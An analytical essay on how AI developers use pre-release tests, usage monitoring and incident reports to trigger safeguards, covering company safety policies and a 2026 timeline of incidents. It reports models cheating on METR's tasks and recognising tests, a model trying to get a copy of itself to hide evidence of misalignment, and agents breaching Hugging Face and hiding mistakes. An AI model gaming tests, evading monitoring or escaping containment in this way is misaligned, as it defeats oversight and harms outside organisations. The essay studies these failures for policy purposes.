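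The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though perhaps not much more, because cloning is still difficult for the newest models. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for designing cloning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, at 30.6%. Even with ten attempts at each task, it failed 14 of the 50 protocol-development tasks. Its failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and a novice would be unlikely to notice the errors because spotting them required familiarity with the experiment.

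Trials like this are slow. METR (2026) says this one took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the newest model in it was six months old. Usage data arrives every day and covers the models people are using now, which helps anyone deciding about the next release. But it would not have answered the trial's question, because Rodriguez and colleagues needed the notebooks to learn which fragments people had used. A company usually has only the conversation, which doesn't show whether anything grew in the dish.

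### Tests that no longer give a clear answer

METR's time horizon is a common measure of what AI agents can do. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

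In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different figures, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

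METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That may well be correct, but METR had to infer it from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because its main test was inconclusive.

A second problem is that models may recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use, or hide some of what they can do. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Observing use helped in this case, because OpenAI's internal monitoring uncovered incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour its developer does not want.

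METR found it reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported this. A future model with a cleaner record might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot check whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. This is a good argument for looking beyond tests, but observed use isn't reliable by itself, because a model might learn to evade the monitoring.

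Benchmarks also stop being useful when models do too well on them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* using item response theory, a statistical method for estimating how much each question reveals about whoever answers it. In the simplest version, a question that a model has probability p of answering correctly provides p × (1 − p) units of information about the model's ability. That is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, but only about 0.02 for one it gets right 98% of the time. They found that many of the biology tasks were no longer informative, but a set of hard tasks still distinguished between models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Developers may therefore still be able to measure progress if they stop relying on the easy questions.

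Some benchmarks have flaws unrelated to difficulty. In the computer-based study, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. One was LAB-Bench, which Anthropic had used to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers asked participants not to look at the answers, and they stopped collecting data early for the other benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may also miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI therefore wrote a new benchmark of 100 routine tasks. Like the cloning benchmark, it shows that researchers can replace tests that are no longer useful, although they have to keep doing so.

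A developer with an unclear result can also act on the worst plausible reading, as OpenAI did with Astra. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have planned for a time horizon of 270 hours. But caution works only if the developer knows the test has failed. If a model deliberately did badly, the developer would see an unremarkable low score and have no reason to doubt it. And if tests can no longer rule anything out, every new model will need the strongest safeguards, and the threshold will no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

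### What users find that testers miss

A released model has far more users than testers, and the users keep experimenting for months. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 includes a request that gets dangerous help from the model. A thousand test conversations would have about a 1% chance of including such a request, while ten million public conversations would include about a hundred. These figures are invented, but the same pattern applies to any rare failure that testers don't know to look for.

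The two novice studies suggest that small groups also don't find the best ways to use a model. In the laboratory study, some participants with AI hardly used it, and 40% never uploaded an image for it to analyse. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outscored the novices they were assisting. People will probably improve with practice, so a trial may underestimate what the same model will help people do a year later. The computer-based study also gave participants several models to combine, while developers usually test their own model in isolation. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

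Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an account gives investigators more information than a single request gives a model. An account may contain hundreds of queries, and investigators may be able to connect it to an actual attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used text from the model. They recommend requiring every company that hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it. In 2024 they wrote that there was no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

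Having many users is less of an advantage than it seems. Most users never attempt anything dangerous, while testers do so deliberately and can use a version of the model that rarely refuses. For a danger that testers already know about, a few hundred such attempts may reveal more than millions of ordinary conversations. A company also has to pick out the few harmful conversations, and its detectors make mistakes. If a model's weights are public or stolen, there may be no logs of its use. And if a user discovers a dangerous capability that testers missed, that user can already exploit it.

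Moving from tests to usage data would also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead red teaming, because a developer that finds a danger it cannot fix would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. The same developer would have as much reason to overlook harmful use in its logs. Outside testing already has limits: METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. But METR could at least run its own tasks on the model and publish three conflicting figures. An outside body checking usage data would depend on the company for the conversations themselves.

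## The case for combining tests, usage data and incidents

Tests fail for different reasons than usage data and incident reports do. A developer could therefore keep its tests and add triggers after release, with either kind of evidence being enough to require safeguards. As an invented example, suppose tests catch 80% of dangerous models, monitoring catches 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Acting on either signal would catch 90% of dangerous models, while requiring both would catch only 40%.

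Restricting a model when either tests or monitoring flag it causes more false alarms. If tests wrongly flag 10% of harmless models and monitoring independently flags 5%, a developer that acts on either signal will restrict 14.5% of its harmless models, compared with 0.5% if it waits for both. Acting on either signal makes sense if missing a dangerous model is far worse than restricting a harmless one, which is also why developers apply safeguards to models they cannot show to be safe. The policy will help less if tests and monitoring tend to miss the same dangerous models, which could happen because a model that hides an ability from testers may hide it from monitors too.

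### The one-way rule

A combined policy also has to specify how much weight to give a clean record. Under a one-way rule, usage data and incidents can justify tighter safeguards or a new test, but a clean record can't justify looser safeguards.

The argument for the rule is that a developer usually learns much more from finding misuse than from not finding it. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to help a novice build a weapon. Within a year, the developer has a 10% chance of finding a convincing case if the model can help, and a 0.1% chance of finding something that looks like one if it can't. A single case would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 99%, but a year without one would lower it only to 47%.

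These results depend heavily on the 10% chance that monitoring would find a case. If that chance were 90%, a quiet year would lower the probability to 9%, and ignoring that drop would be strange. The rule is most convincing for dangers that few people attempt or that monitors seldom notice. For spam, which people attempt constantly, a clean record from a good detector is real evidence.

Even perfect detection doesn't help much with catastrophes. The toy calculation at the start used a limit of one additional successful attack per thousand years. It would take about 3,000 years without such an attack to show, from the record alone and with 95% confidence, that the rate is below that limit.

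Companies also decide how closely to monitor usage and incidents. If clean logs could justify cheaper safeguards, a company with poor monitoring would save money on both monitoring and safeguards. But the one-way rule also gives companies a reason to monitor less, since anything they find can only bring more restrictions. The rule needs to come with a duty to monitor, preferably with an outsider checking compliance.

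The main objection is that safeguards will only grow. With a 20% chance each year of a false alarm that adds a restriction, the chance of at least one unnecessary restriction within ten years is 89%. Much of the burden would fall on legitimate biologists and security researchers, and no amount of harmless use would get the restriction removed.

Defenders can reply that the rule excludes only one reason for loosening safeguards. A developer could still remove a safeguard after a better test shows that the model lacks the ability, or replace it with an equally effective one. This reply is fair as long as such tests exist. But the objection still mostly holds when tests can no longer rule out a danger, as with some of the newest models.

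### Planning restrictions before release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early statement of the combined approach, set out a plan for cases where testing before release falls short. The plan included ways to lift restrictions. O'Brien, Ee and Williams worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed much of the plan from the way companies respond to cyberattacks.

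Besides dangers that testers missed, they were concerned about improvements that users make after release, such as turning a model into an agent. These can come faster than a new base model, which takes months to build.

A deployment correction is a restriction that the developer imposes when it finds such a danger. It can block particular users, limit the number of prompts, remove features, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model. To prepare, the developer works out before release how people might cause harm and chooses thresholds for a response.

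For biological weapons, the suggested threshold is "demonstrable evidence" that someone has used the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen. Evidence that someone has designed a harmless agent using similar capabilities would also count, so the company could act before anyone is hurt. The company would then call an emergency meeting and limit the model to a list of safety-critical users. Everyone else would go back to the previous generation of model until the company fixed the problem.

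O'Brien and colleagues add that the same danger may need further thresholds based on the model's abilities, such as its skill in virology. Their evidence would come from repeated tests of the deployed model, automated checks of requests and responses, user reports, news stories and incident databases. They don't define what makes evidence demonstrable or estimate how often the triggers would fire by mistake, but they warn that too many alerts would exhaust the staff who review them.

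Two invented scenarios show how a company might investigate and fix a problem before it loosens a restriction. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and journalists later discover that people have used agents based on its model to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for most customers, spends several months identifying the culprits and adding other protections, then raises the limit again. In the other, a company withdraws a model because attackers are getting past its filters faster than it can repair them. It makes the model available again after improving the filters and testing the fix, perhaps with outside certification.

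Medical trials offer a precedent. O'Brien and colleagues recount that in 2020, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused a trial after a participant became ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was responsible. After such a pause, an independent safety board investigates and makes a recommendation, which then goes to regulators. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. The process was controversial and cumbersome, which shows the drawback of making it easier to stop than to restart.

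Withdrawing a model becomes harder once other businesses depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. To make withdrawals easier, O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing the possibility into contracts and arranging fallback systems for critical customers, though these measures don't work for models whose weights are public.

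### A safety case that continues after release

*Deployment corrections* left developers to choose the values that would trigger a response. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to calculate such a value. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for an imaginary developer whose model did too well on dangerous-capability tests for the developer to argue that it is harmless, so the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the risk low.

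The limit, T, is a level of expected large-scale harm, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year. Clymer and colleagues don't give T a number. T is a risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues discussed, and the rest of the method is meant to keep the estimated risk below it.

The case covers novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer begins by measuring how much work the safeguards create for such a person:

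1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team, paid for success, tries to get answers to them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. The developer plots how many requests each member has fulfilled against the time spent.
4. It adds time for obstacles that it tests separately. For instance, red-team members keep their accounts when a real user would be banned, and the developer adds the estimated time it would take to get a new one.

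The conditions are meant to make the red team at least as successful as real novices. Its members may work on the requests in any order and use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Every 24 hours in real use, the developer would patch the jailbreaks it had discovered. In the evaluation, it also patches them after every three fulfilled requests, because experts in the example judge that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three answers a day.

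The next step turns the delay into an estimate of harm. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with the protected model available and again with no model available. The difference is the uplift, which it compares with T. Safeguards reduce the risk by making the same progress take longer, so that more people give up first.

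Suppose, with invented figures, that ten novices a year make an attempt. Each needs ninety answers from the model and can use three a day, so without safeguards the work takes 30 days. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. If all ten persist that long, the expected number of successes is one a year. Now suppose the red team's results suggest that getting ninety answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, and only two of the ten will continue for the full 90. Expected successes fall to 0.2 a year. If 0.05 successes a year would have happened without the model, the safeguards have reduced the uplift from 0.95 successes a year to 0.15. A jailbreak that removed the extra 60 days would return the uplift to 0.95.

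This is why the developer keeps testing after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. It follows three policies:

- It doesn't deploy a model whose estimated risk is above T.
- The red team keeps working throughout deployment. It can include members of the public who earn bounties for reporting jailbreaks, and it follows social media and black markets for new methods.
- If the estimate is heading above T, the developer improves the safeguards within one month, or restricts access if it can't.

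Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that one month is arbitrary. To check whether it could be fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak, which lets anyone get the unprotected model's answer to any question. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed T after the jailbreak appeared, because people still needed time to carry out their attempts. If a fix takes a month, the developer has up to two months to notice the problem.

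The three-month figure comes from example settings, so it isn't evidence about any real model. The simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but a well-publicised one might attract more people and shorten that time. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats for future work. They also call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that making every assumption cautious could burden companies with false alarms.

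Even so, the example shows how to write a trigger that fires before the harm occurs. Most of the evidence here comes from tests that continue after release, supplemented by signs of attack outside the company, so "deployment evidence" needn't consist of conversations with real criminals. A well-paid red team's failure to find anything after months of searching is much better evidence than a log with no incidents, because the company knows somebody was trying. A developer could reasonably use such a result to justify removing a redundant safeguard while still following the one-way rule.

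### What company policies say

METR found that nine of the twelve policies public in December 2025 specified when or how often to run evaluations, typically including some after deployment. The three exceptions were xAI's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's. A policy can therefore require tests after release without specifying what in the logs would trigger one.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closer to doing so. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required the company to specify in advance what empirical evidence would show that a system under ASL-3 protections was operating within the accepted risk. It also required a process for regularly reviewing the system's performance. If later evidence didn't match what the company had specified, Anthropic would have a predetermined reason to act.

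Version 2.2 had separate rules for retesting a model's capabilities. It required a full assessment if a preliminary check found that a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. The two signs of this were a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and six months' worth of improvements in ways of bringing out a model's abilities. Neither sign depended on an incident, although the executive responsible for the policy could order an assessment at any time.

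The main sections of version 3.4 do not include the duty to specify evidence in advance. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its test results, any other evidence it considered, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. It must also keep its safeguards as the report describes them or disclose noteworthy changes. Outsiders therefore have more to read but fewer ways to predict how Anthropic would respond to a particular observation.

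Between reports, Anthropic must do a new risk analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. An incident doesn't require one by itself. For weapons that a novice could make, however, Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures over time". It could change how it blocks dangerous requests, but it couldn't weaken the protection just because a year had passed without incidents.

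The Hugging Face breach, which involved OpenAI models, suggests that an incident can reveal an ability more clearly than a test, provided the policy treats incidents as evidence. In February 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyber risk, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required these only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model had not demonstrated it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) said in July that the models in the breach had reportedly operated by themselves for days, which would seem to meet the condition. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

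The breach led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before public release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings, including all internal deployments where they use tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain them. These measures combine tests with evidence from use, but OpenAI settled on them after the breach, so we can't tell from them how it would respond to another.

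In the versions that METR compared, the other large developers defined their thresholds mostly by capability:

- Google DeepMind's levels describe what a model could do "absent mitigation measures". A clean record for a protected model therefore can't show that it is below one.
- Meta bases its moderate and high levels on how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario. It stops development at the critical level if it can't reduce the risk.
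- Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical. Its low level for weapons includes a model that "does not respond to queries" about them, so on this wording alone, refusals could lower a rating.
- xAI lists quantitative thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize", and relies heavily on benchmarks.

NVIDIA takes more account of use. Its risk categories depend on a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and its policy mentions unexpected usage patterns. But the policy sets no threshold at which those patterns would trigger a response. An employee who noticed a sudden rise in questions about malware would still have to persuade someone that the rise was large enough to matter.

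This kind of vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure written commitments rather than what companies do, and they involve some subjective judgment. Still, a company that adopted the best practice in the group on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

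Stelling and colleagues want each policy to pair two measurements. A key risk indicator measures the danger, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the first reaches a set value, the second must reach a corresponding value, or the company should pause. For example, if a model passes a test of its ability to help novices, its safeguards might have to be strong enough that a skilled red team needs at least 60 days to get the dangerous answers. If, after release, that time fell to five days, the company would have to respond even though the model's abilities hadn't changed. Tests before release could set the requirement, and evidence from deployment could show when the company no longer meets it.

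### Required responses in Europe and in nuclear power

The EU's Code of Practice is more definite about when new evidence requires a new risk assessment. Developers that sign it must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must reassess the risks if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include significant changes in the model's abilities or use, serious incidents or near misses involving that model or a similar one, and developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests. For a developer's most capable models, the Code generally requires an updated report at least every six months.

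This is close to the one-way rule, since an incident can force a new assessment but a quiet period doesn't cancel the next report. Evidence about similar models also counts, so one company's near miss could lead another to reassess its own model. The weak point is the word "materially", because the Code gives no number of harmful requests or incidents that would qualify. The developer therefore makes the first judgment, and an outsider who disagreed would need enough information about the incident to challenge it.

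The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does use numbers. One of its performance indicators is the rate of unplanned reactor shutdowns, known as scrams, over the previous four quarters. It expresses the rate per 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year of running at 80% of the time. Each band has a set response, shown here for a plant with no other problems:

| Band | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Response |
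|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | The routine inspections that every plant receives |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 | An extra inspection of the causes and the operator's remedy |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | A broader inspection, including whether the problem extends to other parts of the plant |
| Red | More than 25 | The most extensive inspection, with closer involvement by senior regulators |

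The indicators supplement other checks. The regulator reviews a reactor's design before allowing it to operate, and inspectors visit even if every indicator is green. A good record therefore can't replace the design review or reduce inspections below the routine level. But the regulator can end the extra measures once it is satisfied that the operator has corrected the problem. This answers much of the objection to the one-way rule, because the regulator can lift additional restrictions without lowering the minimum.

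Shutdowns are also useful to count because they usually mean that a safeguard has worked, so the regulator can notice a pattern before anyone is exposed to radiation. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the number of dangerous answers that a second filter caught after the first missed them. But counting these events could make an operator worried about its score hesitate to shut down a reactor, or lead an AI company to make its second filter less sensitive.

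False alarms do little harm in this system because the first response is mild. A reactor that averages one unplanned shutdown per 7,000 hours has about a 2% chance of more than three in that time by chance alone. Across ninety such reactors, one or two a year would enter the white band without any underlying problem, and each would get an extra inspection. An AI policy could similarly make a new test the first response to a worrying figure and reserve withdrawal for stronger evidence.

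Numerical thresholds would be harder to set for AI. Reactors run for decades, and the regulator could draw on a long operating record and detailed models of how accidents happen. A company may replace an AI model before collecting four quarters of data on it, and a threshold for harmful use is useful only if the company can measure that use reliably. The shutdown indicator is also easier to measure than most AI metrics, because everyone at the plant knows when the reactor has stopped.

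## Whether lesser harms give warning before severe ones

Nuclear regulators can learn from unplanned shutdowns because reactors have many of them for every serious accident. Incidents can serve as a trigger for an AI company only if smaller harms share causes with the severe one and occur early enough for someone to act. Such harms probably precede severe fraud but not a biological attack. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, but events since September 2025 allow a limited test of whether smaller ones give warning.

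### The lead-time condition

An incident can work as a trigger only if the lead time is longer than the time a company needs to make use of it:

L > d + r + s

A lesser harm gives useful warning only if the company has time to detect it, report it to someone who can act, and respond before the catastrophe. If these steps take two weeks, one week and four weeks, the lesser harm must come more than seven weeks before the catastrophe. However early it comes, the warning fails if the people who receive the report don't recognise what it means and decide that it doesn't matter.

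Whether a warning comes first is partly luck. Suppose a company learns of lesser events at random moments, on average w times a year, and severe events happen independently c times a year. The chance that the first warning comes at least t years before the first severe event is

P = w/(w + c) × e^(−ct)

The fraction is the chance that a warning comes first, and the exponential is the chance that no severe event then happens during the t years the company needs to respond. A company can raise P by learning of more lesser events or by responding faster.

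### Fraud and biological attacks

In Karnofsky's fraud example, early cases lead banks to improve their detection. The time they have to do so depends on how quickly losses grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals using a model steal $10 million in the first month and that the amount stolen doubles each month. Total losses pass $100 million in the fourth month and reach $10 billion, the lower of Karnofsky's two figures for a catastrophe, after about ten months. Banks that start to respond in the fourth month have about six months left. If the losses doubled every week instead, banks would have about six weeks, which is probably not enough time to install new systems at all of them.

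Fraud has two other advantages. Banks and their customers notice missing money, so the warning doesn't depend on the developer. Cases of fraud also resemble one another, so a defence against the early ones should work against many of the later ones. Waiting for early cases still means accepting some losses in exchange for information, which is much easier to defend when the losses are financial than when people die.

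In the earlier biological weapons example, ten groups try each year and, on average, one succeeds and nine fail. If investigators discover one in ten of the failures and trace it to the model, the company gets an average of 0.9 warnings a year. If it then needs a year to build safeguards, it has a 17% chance of having them in place before the first attack. Responding within a month would raise that chance to 44%, and also discovering half of the failures would raise it to 75%.

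The real odds of a warning could easily be worse. A group that ordered some supplies and gave up leaves little for the police to find, and the police may never learn that the group used a model. The first case that everyone notices could be the catastrophe, which is why OpenAI's framework singles out harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". People planning an attack would probably ask a model for help well before they attempted anything, so usage data could give earlier warning of an attack than incident reports.

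Cyberattacks differ in how much warning they give. After an intruder breaks into one company, others may have months to repair the same weakness. But malicious software that spreads by itself can do most of its damage within hours, as NotPetya did in 2017.

### What a quiet record proves

Companies may be tempted to treat the absence of incidents as reassurance. If the chance of an incident in any one period is p, the chance of getting through n independent periods without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

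n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

Suppose AI models run for n model-years without a catastrophe, where a model-year is one model in use for one year. The 95% upper confidence bound on p, the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe, is the value at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, companies would need about 300 model-years without a catastrophe. Twelve companies had published safety policies by the end of 2025. If each kept two frontier models in service, they would need more than twelve years to collect 300 model-years.

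The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every incident. If people would notice only one in ten, the companies need 3,000 model-years instead of 300. It treats the periods as independent too, but models from the same company share training methods and safeguards, and attackers can choose whichever model suits them. A year without known incidents is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from ten similar models than from ten unrelated ones.

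The biggest problem is that the models keep changing. Suppose companies have used five generations of models for 60 model-years each, again without an incident. If every generation carries the same risk, the record shows that it is below 1% a year. If the risk doubles with each generation, the same record is compatible with a yearly risk of 2.6% for the fifth generation and 5.2% for the sixth, which companies are about to release. Nobody can tell from the record how fast the risk is growing. If the sixth generation can do something that none of the others could, the record puts no limit on the risk from that new ability.

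OpenAI saw a change of this kind in 2026, when employees began using an internal model built to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying to get around it. Years without an incident from the earlier models would therefore have been poor evidence about the new one.

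A record with no incidents is more useful for events that would normally be frequent. A thousand comparable test runs without an attempt to get around a restriction would show that the rate is probably below 0.3% per run. A company can complete that many runs before it replaces a model, but it can't gather 300 years of incident records in that time.

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributed the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

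In the incidents that companies disclosed the following summer, by contrast, models entered other organisations' systems during testing without being asked to attack outsiders. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta admitted its models had hacked real systems during testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among later admissions.

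The Hugging Face breach is the best documented case. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. About an hour and a half later, the agents ran a command with full control of an outside machine. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

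Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it to ask whether OpenAI was among those affected. Four days later, OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible, and it disclosed this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

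The table compares these incidents with two cases in which test results led OpenAI to act.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When it became public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | By September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic banned the accounts and notified victims and authorities |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | By late July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
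| OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions | Before July 2026 | During monitored internal use | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access |
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI paused many research runs, then some training for two weeks |
| OpenAI tests could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra | Early August 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
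| An OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access | 20 September 2026 | During the training run | By 25 September 2026 | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in OpenAI's internal tests | By late September 2026 | By late September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October |

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, which was serious for the company but far below the severe harm defined in OpenAI's framework. The table can therefore show whether small breaches came before a larger one, but not how much warning there would be of a disaster.

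### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had a warning about six weeks before the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. CyberScoop reports that evaluations resumed on 7 July, so OpenAI must have interrupted them at some point. The attack began on 9 July, two days after they resumed.

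OpenAI had enough lead time, because twelve days passed between the alert and the first recovered action, and stopping an evaluation takes much less than that. The tool detected the activity and alerted people who could stop the evaluation, but they misjudged what the alert meant. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

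These warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. If the same staff had received hundreds of similar alerts and correctly dismissed nearly all of them, their decision on 27 June would look more reasonable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May observation and the June alert, so the history of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

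There is still good reason to think the early events were warnings rather than coincidences. OpenAI found that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards for doing so, which can reinforce the behaviour. The minor violations and the breach may therefore have had a common cause, as the nuclear analogy requires.

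Other incidents at OpenAI had begun months earlier. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more cases on 16 September, the earliest from October 2025. In these cases, models had concealed mistakes, uploaded files to the public internet, or communicated between training runs that were supposed to be isolated. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, and it doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious enough to change anyone's mind.

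Anthropic's earliest case may have been a warning that nobody saw. Axios reported that Anthropic announced its discovery after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If Anthropic had only just made the discovery, its first breach had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic did detect the espionage campaign, remove the attackers and publish an account, but it did not set a cyber threshold in response. Three months later, it removed the category of serious cyberattacks from its policy in version 3.0.

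Quicker disclosure might have helped other companies look for the same problem. OpenAI now aims to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or twelve if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, generally those involving third parties, can take longer. If OpenAI had followed the twelve-day target for the May observation, its rivals could have read about it in mid-June. Anthropic might then have searched its own records a month earlier than it apparently did. But the targets are voluntary, and OpenAI decides which category each case falls into.

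Fried and Sabin report a different explanation from security specialists, many of whom think basic security controls could have prevented many of the summer's incidents. If so, the breaches were evidence of weak containment as much as of dangerous models. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both insufficient controls and models that improved faster than the company had expected. This makes it hard to tell from a breach whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a fairly weak model can get out of a badly secured environment.

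### Which evidence moved the companies

OpenAI got its earlier warning about hacking ability from tests. In February 2026, five months before the breach, it released the first model that it treated as High for cyber risk. It also gave a High rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimise the risks before deployment. Only a Critical rating requires it to do so during development too, whatever its plans for release. The other model in the breach, which did most of the damage, was for internal research and was never meant for public release.

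Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. So earlier tests had led to useful safeguards, but the framework did not require them where the agents were running. A lower threshold for action during development might have prevented the breach without any incident trigger.

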